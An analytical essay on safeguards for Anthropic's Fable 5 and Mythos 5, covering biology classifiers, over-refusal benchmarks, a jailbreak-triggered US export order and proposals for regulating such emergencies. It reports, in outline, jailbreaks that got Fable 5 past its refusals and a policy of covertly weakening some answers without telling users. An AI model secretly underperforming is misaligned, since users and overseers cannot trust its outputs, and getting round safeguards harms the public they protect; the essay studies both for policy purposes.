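Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is public and has stricter safeguards, while Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a classifier flagged a request about biology, Fable 5 handed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but that figure covers all users, most of whom had no reason to ask about biology.

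Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains why the company released the model with a crude classifier that it knew would frustrate biologists. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and harmless work in biology often resembles harmful work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Training a classifier that could make such distinctions would take time, and waiting for it would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

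The restriction left biologists no worse off than a delay would have, since they could at least use Fable 5 for other work. Compared with an unrestricted release, they lost about two months of a better model's help with biology, although a government order took Fable 5 offline for 18 days of that time anyway.

In the weeks before its August announcement, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related diversions to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms, lab results or biology homework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

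Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could serve good or bad ends). It gave no detection rate from before or after the change, and readers can't infer one from the 85% reduction. Suppose the old classifier diverted 10,000 harmless requests and ten dangerous ones, and the new one diverts 1,500 harmless requests. The total falls by about 85% whether the new classifier catches all ten dangerous requests or none.

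Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the danger justified such a broad block. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, notes that the company had let third parties review some other risks but had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It adds that Anthropic's own judgement rested largely on subjective evidence.

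### Ten attackers in a million requests

Even a good classifier will block far more harmless requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of them malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will block nine or ten malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The table shows how this changes if the classifier becomes more precise or attackers become more common. The classifier catches 95% of malicious requests in every row.

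| Malicious requests per million | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 9.5 | 1,500 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 11 |

The classifier in the first row is worth using if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than blocking 1,050 harmless ones causes. Suppose a block costs the average user $1 in lost time, because a weaker model still answers, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. The classifier is worthwhile if each malicious request it stops would have added more than about one in 9.5 million to the chance of an attack. If the average block costs $100, because it interrupts a scientist's work, that threshold rises to about one in 95,000. If nine out of ten attackers could also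 get the same help elsewhere, it rises to about one in 9,500.

A developer could reasonably believe that a serious request for help with a biological weapon leads, on average, to more damage than even the last of these figures. The same classifier would be a bad idea against petty fraud. If each malicious request led to $50 of damage on average, even at $1 a block the classifier would cost users about 20 times as much as it saved.

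The overall error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. If 2% of harmless requests are about biology and all the false positives are among them, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests blocks half of the harmless biology requests. A company could truthfully report that it leaves 99% of harmless requests alone while biologists find the model nearly useless.

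The benefit may be smaller than the 95% suggests, because attackers can rephrase a blocked request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a developer that measures its classifier only on first attempts will probably overestimate the protection.

### How often do models refuse legitimate biology?

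Several groups measured refusals in biology in 2026. Their results differ widely, partly because they disagree about what a model should refuse.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. In one hazardous task, the user wanted to produce a protein that an agent could identify as a toxin only by analysing an attached file. The study covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three attempts at each task.

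The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which acted before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%. Refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to the wording of both kinds of task, such as "pathogen" in the routine ones and "DNA assembly" in the hazardous ones.

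The tasks were bound to make such filters look bad, because the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning words while the routine ones were full of them. The results therefore don't mean that models would help with an openly dangerous request more readily than with ordinary research. The benchmark comes from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, that want AI to be useful in biotechnology. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, American Wetware researcher Patrick Boyle, who worked on the benchmark, describes his daily experience of using advanced AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". But he and his colleagues acknowledge that an ideal agent might refuse some of the routine tasks.

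SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found much less over-refusal. In *BioTIER*, its researchers Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. They thought models should answer 144 of the questions for anyone and refuse the other 398 for the general public. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, but it also refused the most of the 398 risky ones, 96.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused only 5.6% of the risky questions.

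Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused were close to a dangerous subject. Better classifiers might therefore refuse fewer of them without letting more attackers through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provides some evidence of this. Between May and July, its refusal rate on risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, while its rate of answering harmless questions changed by at most two percentage points.

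The harmless questions in BioTIER tend to be short and conceptual, unlike the long research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. The two benchmarks also differ on which requests a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues think a public model should refuse detailed questions about general methods for engineering viruses, but that verified researchers should get answers. The benchmarks might therefore disagree about whether a model was wrong to refuse a virologist with a legitimate project. More testing can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much research is worth giving up for safety.

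A higher refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model is better at recognising danger. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts on protein design. Each set repeats the same task with a harmless, a borderline and a high-risk target protein. They scored 19 models with Youden's J, which here is the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero.

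xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting high-risk prompts. But some of the high-risk prompts were about proteins that bind to a toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them.

Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, point out that a refusal can do more damage in automated research than in a conversation. When an agent is working through a chain of steps, the whole process stops if the model refuses one. With a 5% chance of refusal at each of ten steps, about 40% of runs would fail.

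None of these benchmarks measures how much work scientists lose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER to test a new model, notes that a high refusal rate does not show how much users lose when a model refuses legitimate requests. To estimate that loss, someone would have to follow researchers and record how long a block delayed them, whether they found another tool, and whether they gave up.

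### What happens to the people who are blocked?

One researcher has described being blocked while working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in Nigeria. The Nigerian government had called for vaccine research, and the researcher wanted to use the virus's genetic sequences to choose which parts of the virus to include in a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek's model gave much fuller answers, and the researcher used it to design vaccine components that are now ready for laboratory work.

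This is one person's account, and nobody yet knows whether the designs will work. If the account is accurate, the safeguards delayed the project somewhat but did not stop it. They also led the researcher to switch to a model from a developer whose safeguards did badly in BioTIER, and an attacker could have made the same switch. After the switch, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer monitor the work.

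A rule that treats work on dangerous viruses as suspicious will tend to burden scientists in places where those viruses are common. A Nigerian laboratory has more reason to study Lassa virus than a European one does, but it may find it harder to pass a foreign company's checks for verified access. A developer that counts only how many people it blocks may therefore underestimate the damage.

Fable 5's safeguards also made it harder to measure what the model could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the difficulties several independent evaluators had. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Opus took over on about 35%. Evaluators who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal when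 the safeguards triggered, unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus.

Evaluators could therefore either measure a mixture of two models or count refusals as failures. Vals AI, another testing company, did both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from Opus and came second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 alone could answer the questions. The choice made little difference to the company's overall index, because few of its tasks triggered a classifier.

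As part of its monitoring, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations under that condition because it did not want to give Anthropic its secret questions.

These evaluators were mostly measuring general ability, not danger. A developer can also give safety testers a version without classifiers, as OpenAI did for the UK AI Security Institute, but this access depends on the developer's permission. If only testers the developer chooses can see what a model can do, the public has fewer ways to check the company's claim that the model is dangerous enough to restrict.

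### What does a restriction buy if others catch up?

The benefit of a restriction shrinks once attackers can get similar help from an unrestricted model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October. These estimates are based on test scores, which may make open-weight models look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust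 and useful than open ones with similar scores. None of these estimates covers biology separately.

Few open-weight models have strong safeguards in biology, and users can remove the ones they have. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model refused only 47.1% of the risky questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 risky questions at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results measure willingness to help more than uplift. Still, the paper concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

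In the earlier example, a restriction that cost 1 and prevented half of a possible loss of 1,000 was worthwhile if the probability of the danger was above 0.2%. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after four months, making the restriction useless for the rest of the year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the restriction prevents only a sixth of the loss, and the threshold rises to 0.6%. If the developer lifts the restriction when the open-weight model catches up, the cost also falls by two-thirds, and the threshold returns to 0.2%.

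A short lead is therefore a better argument for reviewing restrictions regularly than for having none. Four months may be enough for defenders to repair many software flaws, though not to build new vaccine factories. And if developers restrict each new model at release, the strongest abilities will always reach the public late, even though no single restriction matters for long.

The lead also has to be in the dangerous ability, because an open-weight model that matches Fable 5's average score may still be worse at the laboratory troubleshooting that worried Anthropic.

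### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Needless restrictions might also make people less willing to believe the next warning. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and researchers can compare places with different false-alarm rates.

Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of similar size, so the weather service could not reduce casualties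 simply by issuing more or fewer warnings.

This evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after recent warnings. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how the rate affected their behavior.

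Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no effect.

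A controlled experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) avoids some of these difficulties. Participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Some got advice in which 64% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and others got advice in which 68% were. The group with more false alarms followed the advice less often and trusted it less, but the effect was moderate.

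It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A family can see within an hour that no tornado has come, but a warning about biological weapons may never be shown to be right or wrong. Taking shelter is also much less disruptive than giving up a tool one uses every day. A scientist whom a classifier wrongly blocks several times a week experiences far more false alarms than someone who hears a few sirens a year.

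Anthropic lost credibility when it launched Fable 5, mainly because it kept some of the model's limits secret. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype" to justify monopolistic behaviour. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

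The biology restrictions were visible from the start and affected many more people, yet that dispute did not centre on them. This fits the advice in the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) that openness from the agencies issuing warnings can reduce scepticism. A single episode can't establish how much openness helps, but telling users that a request has been diverted takes a developer very little effort. The main drawback is that attackers also learn which requests to rephrase.

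### Visible costs and invisible benefits

The strongest reply to complaints about over-blocking is that a developer can correct it but can't undo a catastrophe. When frustrated users complain, the company can retrain its classifier, but no later improvement will help people killed in an epidemic that someone used its model to start. Nobody finds out when a safeguard prevents an epidemic, so public debate will tend to give too much weight to the complaints.

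Anthropic's record partly supports this. It reduced biology-related diversions within two months of the launch. In September, Anthropic said its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because it had decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. It had also set up a programme with the US government to give scientists access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities. The next version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

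But some of the harm is hidden and can't be undone. A scientist who expects a refusal may never ask, so never appears in the company's records. If a treatment would save 5,000 lives a year, a one-week delay means about 96 more deaths, and those patients will not know that a classifier played any part. It is hard to say how often a blocked request delays a treatment at all, since most drug development takes years and much of it happens in laboratories and clinics, but the possibility means that a developer can't treat over-blocking as a mere inconvenience.

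Prevented catastrophes are invisible, so a lack of known successes isn't enough reason to dismiss a safeguard. But their invisibility isn't evidence that the safeguard has worked, and a company could use the same argument to defend a useless one. Reviewing blocked requests helps measure unnecessary restriction, but it may not reveal whether the safeguard stops attackers. In the example with ten attackers per million requests, experts who checked 400 randomly chosen blocked requests would get a good estimate of how many were harmless. They would also have about a 68% chance of finding no malicious requests, even though the classifier was stopping 95% of them.

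A company can measure the benefit of a restriction with simulated attacks, as it can for monitoring. If Anthropic had published the share of such attacks its classifier stopped, alongside the fall in diversions, outsiders could have judged whether the August update made Fable 5 more useful without making it less safe.

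## How should regulators act on an uncertain finding?

A company can loosen its own classifier if it blocks too many requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. But to get a government order loosened, it first has to persuade officials, who may not tell it what evidence they have. Anthropic faced this in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a report of a jailbreak, and both models went offline worldwide.

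### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

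Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June during a call about another subject. Amazon has not confirmed this. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes Amazon's motives unclear.

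The next evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

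The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but Bloomberg found that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. A White House spokesperson later called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified, according to The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised access from China.

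The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. According to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and said Anthropic had previously cut off a telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

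Amodei spent three phone calls arguing that the finding was not a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. That account and the claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem could both be partly true, since a company that sees nothing to fix can easily sound as if it is refusing.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

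The government and Anthropic also described the finding differently. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, has given the most detailed outside account. Anthropic showed her the research and, she said, did not pay her. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but after several manual steps it helped produce scripts to test whether repairs worked. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

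Anthropic later reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find all the flaws Fable 5 had found. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but anyone with the report could repeat it.

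Many security researchers shared Anthropic's view. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because other models had similar abilities and Chinese models were only months behind. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. The signatories knew the subject well, but many of them used such models at work, so the order had affected them directly.

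The letter went further than Anthropic by calling the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Stamos was more careful in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept showing that a flaw is exploitable, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack.

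A separate test gave more reason for concern. On 9 June, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team sometimes got it to carry out several malicious steps using software tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that he described this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It is not clear whether this work influenced the order. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

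### The settlement and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

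Lutnick's final letter, quoted in Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, said Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic published more specific commitments to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

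Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier wrongly flags more requests during routine programming. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government ended the dispute by approving a stronger version of safeguards that its testers already rated highly.

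On the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only partners approved by the administration would get a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol before wider release. OpenAI accepted this as a "short-term step", but said it did not think the process should become "the long-term default".

Limiting a model's release is less disruptive than withdrawing the model later, because nobody has built a product on it yet. But the government had no published standard for how dangerous GPT-5.6 would have to be to justify limits, or for what OpenAI had to show before releasing it widely. OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary, though the company had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

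### Was the order needless?

The case for the order depends heavily on what might have happened without it. The two models are the same underneath, so a universal jailbreak could have given any Fable 5 user something close to Mythos 5. The UK institute had made progress towards one within days, and Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually. Anthropic could switch its models back on, but nobody could take back an attack tool that a model had already written. The classified evidence may also have been stronger than the public evidence.

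Sacks added that Anthropic had always told others to put safety first and had now put a consumer product ahead of it. The criticism is fair if Anthropic refused to investigate, but not if it investigated and found the danger minor.

The main argument against the order is that it probably prevented little harm. Other models stayed online, and if they could do everything in Amazon's report, an attacker could just switch to one of them. In the earlier example, if the restriction prevented 1% of the loss instead of half, the threshold for restricting a model would rise from 0.2% to 10%. This argument is strong if officials were worried only about the reported technique, but weaker if they expected a much broader jailbreak.

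The order also covered more than it needed to. Approved organisations were using Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. The reported worry about Chinese access might have justified checking those organisations more closely. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, told Reuters that the order stopped Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

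Other people lost access without warning. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had been using Fable 5 for vital research. Businesses also had to look for hidden connections to the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a company's software might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

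A narrower order might have given most of the protection. The government could have told Anthropic to send every request to review or test code to Opus 4.8 until the company had a better classifier. The hospitals could have kept working, though many programmers would have been annoyed and some dangerous requests might still have got through.

Neither the end of the controls nor Anthropic's changes to its safeguards show whether the controls were necessary. Anthropic made the changes before the controls ended, and it needed to satisfy officials whether or not it agreed with them.

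### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge this. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, therefore began work on a common scale. Anthropic published an early draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
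- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores are. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon.

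Anthropic has so far said little about how a jailbreak's severity level should determine the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The last column below suggests how a developer and a regulator might use the rest of the scale.

| Level | Anthropic's label | A possible response |
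|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Informational | Record the finding and leave the model alone |
| CJS-1 | Low | Repair it in the next regular update |
| CJS-2 | Medium | Repair it by a fixed date and tell government testers |
| CJS-3 | High | Block the affected kind of request while outside testers check the finding |
| CJS-4 | Critical | Act immediately, and suspend the model if a narrower block fails |

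A total risk score can hide differences that should affect the response. One jailbreak might give expert attackers a lot of help but be known only to a trustworthy researcher, which gives the developer time to fix it quietly. Another might offer less help but already be on public forums, where each day of delay lets more people use it.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's finding had no capability gain and would be at level 0. The finding would be at a much higher level if it gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, as the government said. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but independent testers could help by giving the same code to several public models and checking whether they produce the same results.

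A jailbreak's level can also fall over time, because it is judged against existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for a flaw that defenders can now repair. But if the existing tools include other AI models, standards could slip across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warned. California's frontier AI law handles this problem differently. Its test for whether a model poses a catastrophic risk excludes information already available to the public in a similar form, unless the only sources are other AI models.

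### What the laws allow

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department can also require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown explains why applying these powers to Fable 5 was new in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely without receiving its code was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors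 thought the department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators investigate in steps. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can ask a developer for documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, which needs reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk" before issuing one.

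If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can request stronger safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. This option would have suited the Fable 5 case.

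Oddly, the Act sets its vaguest standard of proof for its most disruptive measure. A request for stronger safeguards requires "serious and substantiated concern", but a request to withdraw a model need only be "necessary and appropriate".

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. These reports cover harm that a model has caused or may have caused, so they would usually come too late to warn of a latent hazard.

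California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's parameters, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Amazon's finding would not have counted as a critical safety incident. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but the law has no procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market.

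New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties but a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

State officials may learn a lot about a developer's precautions under these two laws, but the laws don't let them order a temporary restriction. The US Commerce Department, however, claims the power to impose a worldwide one in an evening. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that Congress should create a statutory process for testing and approving advanced models.

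### Designing an emergency power

Written reasons would make such a process fairer and more useful. Anthropic could not fix a jailbreak efficiently while it was unsure which one worried the government. Publishing the details immediately could help attackers, so a regulator could give the full reasons to a few of the developer's staff, with security clearance if necessary, and publish a summary after the fix. Outsiders could then check whether later evidence supported the order.

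The standard of proof for a regulator's order should depend on how disruptive the order is and how long it lasts. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a jailbreak is seriously dangerous. Suspending the model causes a loss of 1 unit a day, and leaving a truly dangerous model online would cause an average loss of 30 units a day. A three-day test would detect 90% of real dangers and raise no false alarms. Suspending the model during the test would cause a loss of 3 units, compared with an expected loss of 4.5 units from leaving it online, so the regulator should suspend it.

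If the test finds nothing, the chance of serious danger falls to about 0.5%. Another day's suspension would still mean a loss of 1, while leaving the model online would now have an expected loss of only 0.16, so the regulator should lift the suspension, even though it was right to impose it. If the test isn't ready after three days, the probability is still 5% and the suspension should continue. Officials should therefore be able to extend the order, but only if they justify it again in writing, as with a developer's own safeguards.

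The first review should include a comparison with tools that are already available. For a finding like Amazon's, this comparison might take testers only a day or two, and the result could change the decision. The government does not appear to have published one. Government testers should run it, because the developer wants it to show that the danger is small, while a competitor may want the opposite. They should also consider whether the available tools are too dangerous, in which case a rule for all of them would make more sense than an order against one company.

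Equal treatment was a particular problem in June. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the order did not cover an OpenAI product that CyberScoop described as having similar abilities. A White House official told Axios that the military dispute was unrelated, but without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to check. If a rule named the dangerous ability and applied to any model that had it, a company would have less reason to suspect retaliation, and officials could better defend themselves against the accusation.

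Appeals have to be fast to be useful in an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual federal law on court challenges to agencies, so a company or customer mainly has to argue that officials exceeded their authority. A court could decide that question without examining whether the jailbreak was dangerous. A small independent panel with technical expertise and access to classified evidence could review the facts within a few days and leave the legal questions to a judge.

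These protections don't have to delay an urgent order. Under the EU's rules, a developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It also has to state its exact grounds and tell the developer how to appeal. Under a similar rule, the US government could still have restricted Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to explain why and consider Anthropic's comparison with other models soon afterwards.
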